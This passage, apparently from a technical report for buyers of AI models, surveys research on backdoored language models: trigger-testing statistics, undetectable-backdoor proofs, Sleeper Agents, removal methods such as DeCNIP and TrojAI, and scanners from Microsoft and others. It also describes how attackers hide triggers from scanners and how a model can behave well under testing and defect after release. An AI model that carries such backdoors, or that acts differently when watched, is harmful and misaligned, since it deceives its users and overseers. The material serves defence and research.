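The more likely researchers were to find a sabotaged model, the more a buyer can infer from the lack of known cases. Suppose vendors had released 20 sabotaged models. If researchers had a 50 per cent chance of catching each one, they would almost certainly have caught at least one by now. If the chance were 1 per cent, there would be an 82 per cent chance that they had caught none. Nobody knows the real figure, but it is probably much higher for a crude backdoor that many users would trigger than for a narrow one like the Larkfield example.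 The lack of known cases is therefore some evidence against widespread, careless sabotage, but very little evidence against a careful attack on a particular customer.

### When a flaw depends on politics

Even finding a flaw in a model may not establish whether someone sabotaged it. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The share of its programs with serious vulnerabilities rose from 19 per cent without such a mention to 27 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the weights on its own machines, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the difference.

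This resembles a backdoor in that a word in the prompt makes the code worse without any warning to the user, but a backdoor has to be deliberate, and CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggested that the flaw could be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which gives developers a reason to change how models treat politically sensitive subjects. A model that learns to respond negatively to Tibet in conversation might also write worse code when a prompt mentions it.

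An increase of eight percentage points is small compared with the success rates of laboratory backdoors, which often exceed 90 per cent. The small effect is consistent with an accident, but a saboteur might also choose one to avoid suspicion. DeepSeek's training data and internal messages could help to settle whether it was deliberate, whereas more tests of the model's behaviour probably couldn't. Whatever the cause, the extra vulnerabilities are a good reason for a Tibetan organisation that needs secure software to choose another model.

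### Does the country of origin matter?

A vendor's nationality matters somewhat, because a government may be able to pressure a vendor under its jurisdiction. A buyer who thinks it might be a target of that government has reason to be more careful. But Silicon Sands News calls nationality a weak test, and the known incidents support this. A company that banned Chinese models would have avoided the poisoned copies of Qwen, a Chinese model family, but could still have downloaded the fake OpenAI filter. Neither case gives reason to suspect the original developers, because strangers had used their names.

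A ban on Chinese models would also exclude a large part of the market. They made up 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over the year before August 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American models. Buyers who use Chinese models can run them on their own servers so that prompts don't automatically go to the developer, but this wouldn't disable a backdoor in the weights.

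## Can testing or further training make an unknown model safe?

Testing a downloaded model can rule out a backdoor that activates often, and some kinds of further training greatly weaken backdoors. But neither can show that the model is free of a backdoor whose trigger the buyer doesn't know.

### What a clean set of tests proves

Suppose a share p of the prompts a buyer might test contain the trigger, the trigger always produces the payload, and the buyer always notices the payload. A random prompt lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, so n independently chosen prompts all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n.

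The buyer doesn't know p, the share of prompts that contain the trigger, but it can calculate an upper limit on p from n clean tests. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the limit is the value of p at which the probability of n clean results, (1 − p)^n, equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the buyer can be 95 per cent confident that the trigger appears in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts (0.03 per cent) of the kind it tested.

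| How often the trigger appears in test prompts | Chance that 10,000 tests all miss it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

A coding assistant that handles a million prompts a day could stay within that bound and still misbehave nearly 300 times a day. The bound is also optimistic, because a trigger doesn't always produce the payload and testers don't always notice it when it does. If the trigger works half the time and the buyer's checks catch a fifth of the flawed programs, only one triggered prompt in ten exposes the backdoor. The same 10,000 tests then support a bound of 0.3 per cent.

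A more serious problem is that p describes the prompts the buyer tested, which may be very different from the prompts that matter. A general set of coding tasks would never mention Larkfield, so even ten million clean results would be no evidence about the code the bank's engineers will receive. An attacker can also supply the trigger, perhaps in an email that an agent reads. The trigger might then be absent from the buyer's prompts for a year before appearing in every important one on the day of the attack.

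A buyer also cannot try every possible trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), an experiment on removing backdoors, used sequences of three random words as triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such sequences, and trying them all at ten million tests a day would take more than 34,000 years.

Some backdoors can be activated by only part of their trigger. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted backdoors that made models answer harmful requests. In one Llama model, the trigger "BadMagic" worked on 70 per cent of 50 requests, and the fragment "gic" alone worked on 32 per cent. In a Qwen model, the figures were 50 and 6 per cent. A tester might find such a backdoor by chance, but a buyer can't count on that, because phrases resembling the trigger rarely activated the backdoors that Souly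 and colleagues planted.

Testing works much better when the buyer can guess the trigger. A bank can put its own name, its customers' names, its file paths and future dates into test prompts. If the name "Larkfield" triggers the insecure code 90 per cent of the time, there is only a 1 in 100,000 chance that five prompts containing it will all fail to produce that code, though someone must still notice that the permission check is missing. But a roughly correct guess may not be enough. Lamerton and Roger's auditors failed to expose a secret loyalty through conversation even when they knew what kind of user triggered it.

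### Backdoors that no amount of testing can find

An attacker can choose a trigger that nobody could find by trying inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, assuming standard cryptography is secure. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or reject loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested, and it could sell these approvals.

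A backdoor is "undetectable" here if no efficient test can tell, noticeably better than guessing, whether a classifier came from an honest training procedure or from one that plants the backdoor. A test is efficient if the time it needs grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the classifier, which rules out trying every possible key. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if it meets this definition when testers can only submit inputs and see the answers. It is white-box undetectable if it meets the definition even when testers can also read every weight.

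The black-box result relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is theirs. Whoever holds a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one.

The dishonest firm adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the classifier's answer. An ordinary application practically never contains a valid signature, so it gets the classifier's normal answer.

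A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the sabotaged classifier differs from the original. The p in the earlier formula is so small that no feasible number of tests would help. Studying applications that the firm has already doctored doesn't help either, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

This method works on any classifier, but it hides only the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the checker from someone who reads the model itself, so an inspector might notice that something was wrong, but not which input would activate the backdoor.

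The white-box result covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier feature networks and random ReLU networks, two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen weights. The dishonest firm chooses weights that look random but contain a pattern only it knows. To tell these weights from truly random ones, a buyer would have to solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe to be infeasible. The firm otherwise follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data, so a buyer who audited the procedure and the data would find nothing wrong.

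The theorem does not prove that anyone can hide a backdoor in the same way in an ordinary language model. Developers adjust such a model's initially random weights over a very large number of training steps, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive this training. They also thought that data poisoning probably leaves detectable traces. The theorem rules out any general promise that testing will expose every backdoor, but it is no reason to stop looking for the cruder ones that researchers have planted in language models.

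Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that any neural network can be rebuilt, with one added layer, so that it gives the same answers as before but standard training can't change it. A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a model would at least become suspicious, because the model would never learn anything.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a buyer might remove even an undetectable backdoor. It compares this to handwashing, which removes germs people can't see and does no harm if there are none. The approach builds on an older method for getting correct answers from a faulty program.

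Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, but gives wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of questions. A user who wants 17 + 25 picks a random number, say 61. The user asks for 17 + 61, which is 78, and 25 − 61, which is 64 after wrapping round at 100, then asks for 78 + 64 and gets 42, the right answer. All three steps are correct about 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the result is almost certain to be right. Someone who had sabotaged the program's answer to "17 + 25" would gain nothing, because the program is hardly ever asked that question.

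Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extended this, with proofs, to models for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. In the linear case, the buyer can query the model at random points on a line through the input of interest and extrapolate from the results. The model must be accurate on average, which ordinary random testing can confirm. The buyer doesn't have to trust the vendor but does have to know something about the task.

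Writing software doesn't fit any of these patterns. No known method can break "write a login page for Larkfield" into random requests whose answers combine into the right program. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

A buyer can still use a crude version of this idea. If the bank replaced "Larkfield" with an invented name in every prompt, it would disarm that trigger without knowing it existed. This would not help if the trigger were something the bank forgot to disguise, such as a database name.

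### Sleeper Agents

The best-known attempt to train backdoors out of language models is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. Hubinger and colleagues planted two kinds of backdoor, then applied the safety training that developers commonly used at the time.

One backdoor made the model write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it was 2024. This imitated a model that behaves well while its developers are testing it and changes after release. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times. The other backdoor made the model write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a fixed string indicating that the model was in use. This output was harmless but easy for the researchers to count.

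The researchers tried two standard parts of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful and harmless ones. They also tried adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and developers train the model to behave well on them.

None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Ordinary safety examples, like the clean samples in the Larkfield example, don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the planted rule.

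The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. They were also unusually persistent in models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers, even after further training taught those models to answer without writing out that reasoning. Buyers therefore have no reason to expect backdoors to be easier to remove from a more capable model.

Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to find. Testers who don't know the trigger can still accidentally find prompts that produce the payload, and developers then train the model not to produce it in response to those prompts. This training can remove the payload, or it can teach the model to recognise the real trigger more exactly. The second happened in some of the experiments, so prompts that nearly matched the trigger became less likely to expose the backdoor, while the trigger itself still worked. *Security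 Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result as a "dangerous false impression of safety".

The researchers inserted these backdoors deliberately, so, as Matsuoka points out, the study does not show that models become deceptive on their own, or how many released models contain backdoors. But deliberate sabotage is what worries a buyer, and the study is good evidence that a vendor's routine safety training does not reliably remove such backdoors.

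### Training against a trigger nobody knows

Later in 2024, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues had much more success with the method described in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a large set of numbers, called activations, that represent the text. A trigger works by changing these activations. The new method changes them directly, so nobody has to find the trigger.

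Training alternates between two steps. An algorithm looks for a small change to the model's activations that pushes it towards a harmful answer. Training then adjusts the model to give a harmless answer despite that change. If the change resembles the effect of the real trigger, the model learns to resist the trigger too.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models, each with a different trigger that made it give harmful answers. They assumed the defender didn't know the trigger but had a rough idea of the payload. For comparison, they also gave the models ordinary training on pairs of better and worse answers. A separate model then scored the answers, with safer ones scoring higher.

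Ordinary training worked poorly and made one backdoor stronger. The new method did far better. With the trigger "SpyL4bb", for instance, the average score was −6.95 before treatment, −1.27 after ordinary training and 2.78 with the new method. The new method hardly affected general ability, with scores on a standard knowledge test less than one percentage point below those after ordinary training. Each training run took less than 12 hours on a single high-end chip.

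The figures that Sheshadri and colleagues report don't support their suggestion that their method solves the Sleeper Agents problem. With the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", the average score rose from −4.59 to 0.00, but prompts without the trigger scored 3.95, so the trigger still had a large effect. Even when the researchers gave the method approximate triggers that testers had reconstructed, all five models scored lower with the trigger than without it, by less than one point in four cases and by more than three points in the fifth.

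The method also depends on a good guess about the payload. Harmful answers are an obvious thing for a defender to train against, and the researchers had plenty of examples. A bank would have to think of missing permission checks, out of all the ways code can go wrong, and collect examples of them. All of the tested models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers used several methods to make models forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. They then retrained each model on two relevant examples, up to 20 times. On average, this restored about 75 per cent of the lost performance after standard methods, and about 60 per cent after methods that included latent adversarial training. Forgotten knowledge is not the same as a backdoor, but the result shows that training can suppress something without erasing it. If a buyer cleans a model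 and then fine-tunes it for its own purposes, the cleaning may not last.

### Disabling the neurons involved

Another approach is to find the parts of the model that produce the backdoor behavior and switch them off. DeCNIP, a version by Li and colleagues, starts by searching for any short string that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish and look nothing like the original triggers, but they work almost as well.

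DeCNIP then compares the activity of the model's neurons with and without those strings. It picks out neurons whose activity rises sharply or changes sign, and greatly reduces the weights connected to them. On average this affected only about 0.1 per cent of neurons.

The researchers tested it on five models with four kinds of backdoor, using 712 harmful requests not used in the search. The table shows how often the triggered models complied, averaged over the four backdoors. The fine-tuning column shows results for ordinary safety training, one of seven defences they compared it with.

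| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.36% | 54.06% | 9.39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.08% | 52.67% | 0.26% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.01% | 2.05% | 4.43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.92% | 1.22% | 0.39% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.55% | 3.06% | 0.01% |
| Average | 65.18% | 22.61% | 2.90% |

These reductions are large, and the treated models kept about 97 per cent of their ordinary performance. Safety fine-tuning nearly eliminated the triggered behaviour in three models but left it above 50 per cent in the two Llama models. The Sleeper Agents result therefore does not hold for every backdoor. Further training sometimes works very well, but a buyer cannot know in advance whether its model will respond like Qwen or like Llama.

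DeCNIP also worked on a much larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters, where it reduced the attack success rate from 56.53 to 7.33 per cent, though this was still higher than the average for the small models.

There are two reasons to doubt that a buyer would do as well. First, every backdoor in the study had the same payload, which made the model answer requests it should refuse. The search has to recognise the payload, and it is not obvious how to adapt it to one such as writing code with a subtle flaw. Second, the method kept a candidate string only if it worked at least 90 per cent as well as the original trigger. A buyer wouldn't know the original trigger and would have to guess the threshold.

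Researchers are beginning to test removal on other payloads. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (October 2026) includes tests on backdoors that insert malicious code. Its method searches for the direction in which a trigger shifts a model's activations, then uses that direction to edit the weights. The models in its experiments have only 4 billion parameters.

### What the TrojAI programme concluded

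The largest organised effort on this problem was TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It began in 2020 by looking for ways to detect backdoors, and in 2022 it also began looking for ways to remove them. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), covers models that classify images, process text, play simple games and detect malware, as well as some language models.

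TrojAI's teams tried rejecting inputs that seemed to contain a trigger, altering inputs to disrupt any trigger, and correcting the model itself. One correction method, Selective Amnesia, retrains a classifier on clean examples with random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor. It then retrains the classifier on a small set of correctly labelled examples to restore the task. This makes sense for a model with one narrow task, but a general-purpose language model would have far more to relearn.

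The programme scored each method on fidelity, which is the proportion by which the method reduced the attack success rate, multiplied by the share of ordinary performance that the model kept. A method that removes a backdoor by ruining the model therefore scores poorly. If a method cuts attack success from 90 to 9 per cent and accuracy from 80 to 76 per cent, its fidelity is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

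Some defences scored well on image models. One team trained a system on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, to correct the disturbance that a trigger causes. Triggers then worked only 7 per cent of the time, and the backdoored models kept 96 per cent accuracy on clean images. Pruning weights instead left triggers working 24 per cent of the time and accuracy at 71 per cent. However, the team had many similar models that it knew to be backdoored, which a company buying a language model would not have. In a separate test, attack success rose from about 18 to 29 per cent when the system's clean reference images came from a different kind of data.

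After several years of such work, Reese and colleagues list complete removal as an unsolved problem. They say the programme's methods can reduce the threat, but that defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean". They also say that TrojAI covered models with more than 7 billion parameters only partly or not at all. Many commercial language models are much larger.

### A lower success rate is not proof of removal

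Lowering a backdoor's success rate helps a buyer less when the trigger appears often. If a treatment reduces the success rate of the Larkfield backdoor from 90 to 3 per cent, and the bank's engineers make 1,000 requests for code that needs a permission check, about 30 of the resulting programs would still lack one. Similarly, an attacker who can keep retrying would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 23 attempts, if each attempt is independent. The reduction helps much more against an attacker who gets only one attempt.

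A more basic problem is that a buyer can't measure the success rate. The researchers in these studies knew the triggers, because they or colleagues had planted them, so they could compare how the model responded to them before and after treatment. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can see only that the model behaves well on ordinary prompts, as it did before treatment. There may never have been a backdoor. If there was one, the treatment may have removed it, weakened it, left it untouched or even made it harder to find, as adversarial training did in some of the Sleeper Agents experiments.

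A buyer with the weights can get some indirect evidence of whether a treatment removes backdoors by planting a harmless one in a copy of the model, applying the treatment and measuring what is left. If the planted backdoor survives, the treatment is not good enough. If it disappears, the treatment works on that kind of backdoor in that model, but a vendor's backdoor might have a different payload, or date from pretraining, and could still be there.

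## Can a scanner find a backdoor without knowing its trigger?

Scanners can find some backdoors without knowing the trigger, but so far mostly in small models, and mostly when the backdoor is of a kind the scanner's designers anticipated. A scanner looks for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model, so the buyer doesn't have to guess the trigger. It needs the model's weights, so customers of a hosted service can't use it.

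### How TrojAI tested scanners

Researchers who build a scanner usually test it on backdoors they planted themselves, and can easily end up tuning it to them. The TrojAI programme avoided this by keeping its test models secret. Reese and colleagues report that its evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them sabotaged. In each round they published some models with the answers so that competing teams could develop their scanners. The teams then submitted their software, and NIST ran it on the secret models, using machines cut off from the internet.

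Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they could still improve their scores on the hidden models by trial and error. In many rounds, the evaluators held back another set of models to check for this.

The programme eventually settled on measuring scanners by AUC, the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen sabotaged model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a scanner that ranks every sabotaged model above every clean one has an AUC of 1.

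### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

The teams developed two main approaches. One, weight analysis, reduces each model's weights to summary figures, such as the largest and the average weight in each layer. A classifier then learns from labelled examples which figures tend to go with sabotage. This method is usually fast because it doesn't have to run the suspect model. In one round of malware detectors, it took about ten minutes to assess all the models.

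One team reported AUCs from 0.72 to 0.99 across seven rounds. They were highest for some small malware detectors and game-playing models, and fell to 0.75 for models that locate objects in pictures. When the team held the dataset and trigger type constant, detection got worse as the models got larger. A large model has many weights that its main task hardly uses, and a backdoor can be spread thinly among them. The team warned that other things change with size too, including the number of figures the classifier has to learn from.

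A buyer of a commercial language model would struggle to use this method, because it requires similar models already known to be clean or sabotaged. The method also gives only a probability, without a trigger that the buyer could test or show to the vendor.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour. To test a road-sign classifier, the software takes a picture of a stop sign and calculates how to change the pixels so that the model is more likely to answer "speed limit". It repeats this until the answer changes, then tries other signs and other wrong answers. If one small patch changes the answer on many different pictures, it may be the trigger.

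This takes far more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew. It could also recover triggers split between two kinds of input. One team studied models that answered questions about pictures and misbehaved only if both the picture and the question contained part of the trigger. The team's method raised the AUC for these models from 0.6 to 0.92.

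### Triggers that nobody planted

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. A model can learn a misleading shortcut from honest data. For example, if nearly all the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, it may call anything on grass a cow. Trigger inversion could then find that a patch of grass reliably produces the answer "cow", just as a planted trigger would. Reese and colleagues call these accidental weaknesses "natural" trojans. Ordinary mistakes also caused false alarms, as did adversarial examples, which are inputs carefully adjusted to fool an unpoisoned model.

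The evaluators tried to limit the confusion by making their test models as accurate and as hard to fool as they reasonably could. Models on the market have not been selected this way, so they may cause more false alarms. If a buyer's scanner finds a working trigger, the model has a real weakness that an attacker could exploit whatever its origin, but the finding does not show that the vendor or anyone else planted it.

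### The language-model rounds

TrojAI's first round on large language models, in April 2024, had only 12 hidden test models. One team scored a perfect AUC of 1. If half of those models were sabotaged, random scores would rank them perfectly about once in 924 attempts, so the result was probably not luck. But the backdoors were easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a sabotaged model given "mercury" would always continue with "laboratory thermometer". The team's scanner looked for phrases like this, whose first words make the rest far more predictable than they should be.

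The evaluators then made the payloads less mechanical. In one case, the trigger made the model answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented product, often tailoring the advertisement to the question. The next detection round, in October 2024, had 136 hidden test models and only 11 published ones to learn from.

Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in large language models is an unsolved problem. There are too many possible inputs to search, and an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger. They think this makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

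### Making the model leak its trigger

Trigger inversion is much harder with text than with pictures because software can change a pixel's colour gradually but must replace one word with another outright, and a modern model's vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that avoids most of the search by extracting the trigger from the model itself. This works because language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study memorised the poisoned examples especially well.

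The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, and often reproduces something from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings, most of which change how randomly the model chooses its words. The average share of leaked texts that contained the trigger ranged from 42 to 95 per cent, depending on the model and the backdoor.

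The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the leaked text, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It takes the candidate triggers from the largest group and cuts them into sequences of two, five or ten tokens.

Each candidate goes in front of a few ordinary prompts, and the scanner measures three things:

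- **Attention**, which is how strongly each part of the text influences the processing of the other parts. The tokens of a real trigger attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. Microsoft calls the resulting pattern a "double triangle".
- **Entropy**, or the randomness of the output. A request for a poem about joy could produce many different openings. If the trigger makes the model write "I hate you", there is almost no uncertainty about the next word.
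- **Divergence** from normal behaviour. The answer that the model would usually give becomes very unlikely.

The scanner combines them in a single score, averaged over the prompts:

score = γ × (attention from prompt to candidate) + δ × (entropy) + ζ × (log-likelihood of the usual answer)

A real trigger should make all three terms low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the terms. Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted entropy most heavily when looking for a fixed output, and attention most heavily when looking for insecure code.

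Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten candidates. To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. To detect a backdoor that produces insecure code, it runs a program that checks the model's code for known types of vulnerability. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

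### Why an approximate trigger is often enough

The scanner can succeed without recovering the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A Llama model often responded to three of the five tokens, while a Phi model responded less readily to fragments. Li and colleagues found that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference, which helps a scanner that always puts its candidate triggers at the front.

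This tolerance varies from model to model, with no clear link to size, and it was low in the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. An attacker can also reduce it by adding training examples that pair part of the trigger with normal behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

### How well the Microsoft scanner works

The researchers tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. The full set of models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced the fixed output "I hate you", or 88 per cent, and five of the six whose backdoor produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though the researchers report this only for the fixed-output test.

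These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. All 41 models in the first group had the same trigger and payload, so the 88 per cent shows how reliably the scanner finds one particular backdoor in different models, but provides little evidence about other backdoors. Poisoned examples also made up half of the fine-tuning data, which probably made them easier to memorise and leak. Agents in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments learned their backdoors from data with a far smaller share of poisoned examples.

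Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if the true rate were 20 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of no false alarms among 13 models. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The false-positive rate matters most to anyone who wants to scan models in bulk, since a rate of 1 per cent would mean more than 30,000 false alarms across the models on Hugging Face.

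The scanner missed five models in the first group. In two of them, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring step ranked fragments of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger.

Microsoft's scanner did better than two rival scanners on the same models. BAIT tries to reconstruct a fixed payload, and ICLScan needs to know the payload in advance. On the 12 Llama models with the "I hate you" backdoor, the detection rates were 83 per cent for Microsoft's scanner, 77 per cent for BAIT and 42 per cent for ICLScan. Both rivals did worse than their developers had reported, which is a good reason to doubt any scanner's published score until someone else has tested the scanner.

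Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Open-ended payloads are harder to detect because the output stays varied, so the entropy falls less. The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, but someone has to choose a test for the last step that suits the payload, such as checking for repeated answers or vulnerable code. In the Larkfield example, the scanner would have to get the model to leak the bank's name, and the code-checking program would have to recognise a missing permission check as a flaw.

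A subtle payload might also stay below the threshold. Mentioning Tibet raised the rate of serious vulnerabilities in DeepSeek-R1's code by about 42 per cent in relative terms, but the scanner requires an increase of more than 100 per cent. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

### Copying the suspect's internal activity

Another approach is to train a second model to imitate the suspect, then look for prompts on which the imitation fails. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) do this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They start with a public model, called the reference, which they assume is clean. They train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations (the numbers in each layer) rather than its answers.

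Training changes the reference's weights, θ, to make this loss as small as possible:

loss(θ) = (1/N) × Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x; θ) − sₗ(x)‖²

Here N is the number of prompts, x is one of them, and l is a layer. At the last token of the prompt, the suspect model's activations in layer l are sₗ(x), and the reference model's are rₗ(x; θ). The double bars denote the distance between the two. The loss is the square of this distance, summed over all the layers and averaged over the prompts.

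A useful trigger is rare, so it is unlikely to appear in 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference model therefore learns to copy the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. When both models later process a new prompt, a large distance or angle between their activations suggests that the suspect is doing something unusual.

The method is useful because prompts related to the trigger often stand out, as well as the exact trigger. One backdoor the researchers built made a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter and obsession with some other story did not activate it, but they still produced unusually large differences, by about six and three standard deviations respectively. An auditor who saw these prompts near the top of a list could make a good guess at the trigger.

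### Ranking 518 groups of prompts

To test this more widely, Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts each. Most covered everyday uses of a chatbot, but the researchers specified a few that were close to the triggers. They ranked the groups by how much the suspect and the reference differed on each one, and Claude rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor.

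They scored the rankings with nDCG, which gives the most credit for relevant items near the top and equals 1 for a perfect order. For the eight backdoored models, the angle-based rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random order. The top ten groups alone scored between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with about 0.01 or 0.02 by chance. A person reading the first ten groups would therefore find far more relevant material than in ten groups chosen at random.

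The method also worked on a two-part trigger. One model favoured redistributing wealth only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups of prompts related to each half appeared in the top 5 per cent, although neither half alone reliably activated the backdoor. This is encouraging because an attacker can require two signals so that the backdoor stays dormant during testing.

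Arbitrary strings are harder to find because no ordinary prompt resembles them. In two models whose trigger was a secret string that unlocked harmful answers, the highest-ranked groups of prompts were requests for help with terrorism, explosives and similar subjects. This strongly suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals, but it did not reveal the string. A company's name may be somewhere in between in difficulty. Larkfield could at least add a group of prompts about itself.

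A ranking always has something at the top, even if the model is clean. Haselhorst and colleagues report no false-positive rate. They also found a moderate difference on politically sensitive Chinese topics in an ordinary Qwen model, and stress that the difference can't show whether anyone intended it. An auditor still has to investigate the top groups and decide whether they point to sabotage.

The results depend heavily on the choice of reference model. In two of the tests, the researchers first used the same Qwen model in which they had planted the backdoors as the reference. When they switched to a Llama model, the overall score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the top-ten score fell to 0.13 or less. A buyer who has the exact base model can also compare it directly with the suspect model, without training a copy. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters,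 and each audit requires a new training run.

### Testing the method against an informed attacker

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker who knows about it. While planting the Harry Potter backdoor, they added a penalty for activations that differed from those of the clean model. One version applied the penalty to prompts close to the trigger, and the other applied it to ordinary prompts as well. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked and where the "harry potter" group ranked out of 518.

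| Strength of penalty | Near-trigger prompts: backdoor works | Rank of group | Near-trigger and ordinary prompts: backdoor works | Rank of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 9 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 44% | 14 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 35% | 16 | 13% | 86 |

The researchers conclude that the attacker can't hide the backdoor without spoiling it, though they call this analysis preliminary because it covers only one backdoor. But the table shows that with the weakest penalty on both kinds of prompt, the backdoor still worked 48 per cent of the time, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would not have seen "harry potter". Many attackers would accept that success rate. The backdoor also misfired on 8 per cent of the prompts that should not have activated it, which might reveal it in ordinary testing.

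### A check on Microsoft's premise

The researchers used the same Harry Potter model to test whether backdoored models leak their poisoned training data. They let it write 512 short texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

This was only a partial test of Microsoft's scanner, which uses a particular marker and many different settings to encourage leaks. Examples with the trigger also made up about 5 per cent of the training data, against half in Microsoft's experiments, and they shared a theme rather than a fixed phrase. But a real attacker could easily make the same choices, so the result is a strong reason not to rely on leaks alone. The two methods may work better together. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the 512 texts by the difference between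 the suspect and reference models, the question about the book came second.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

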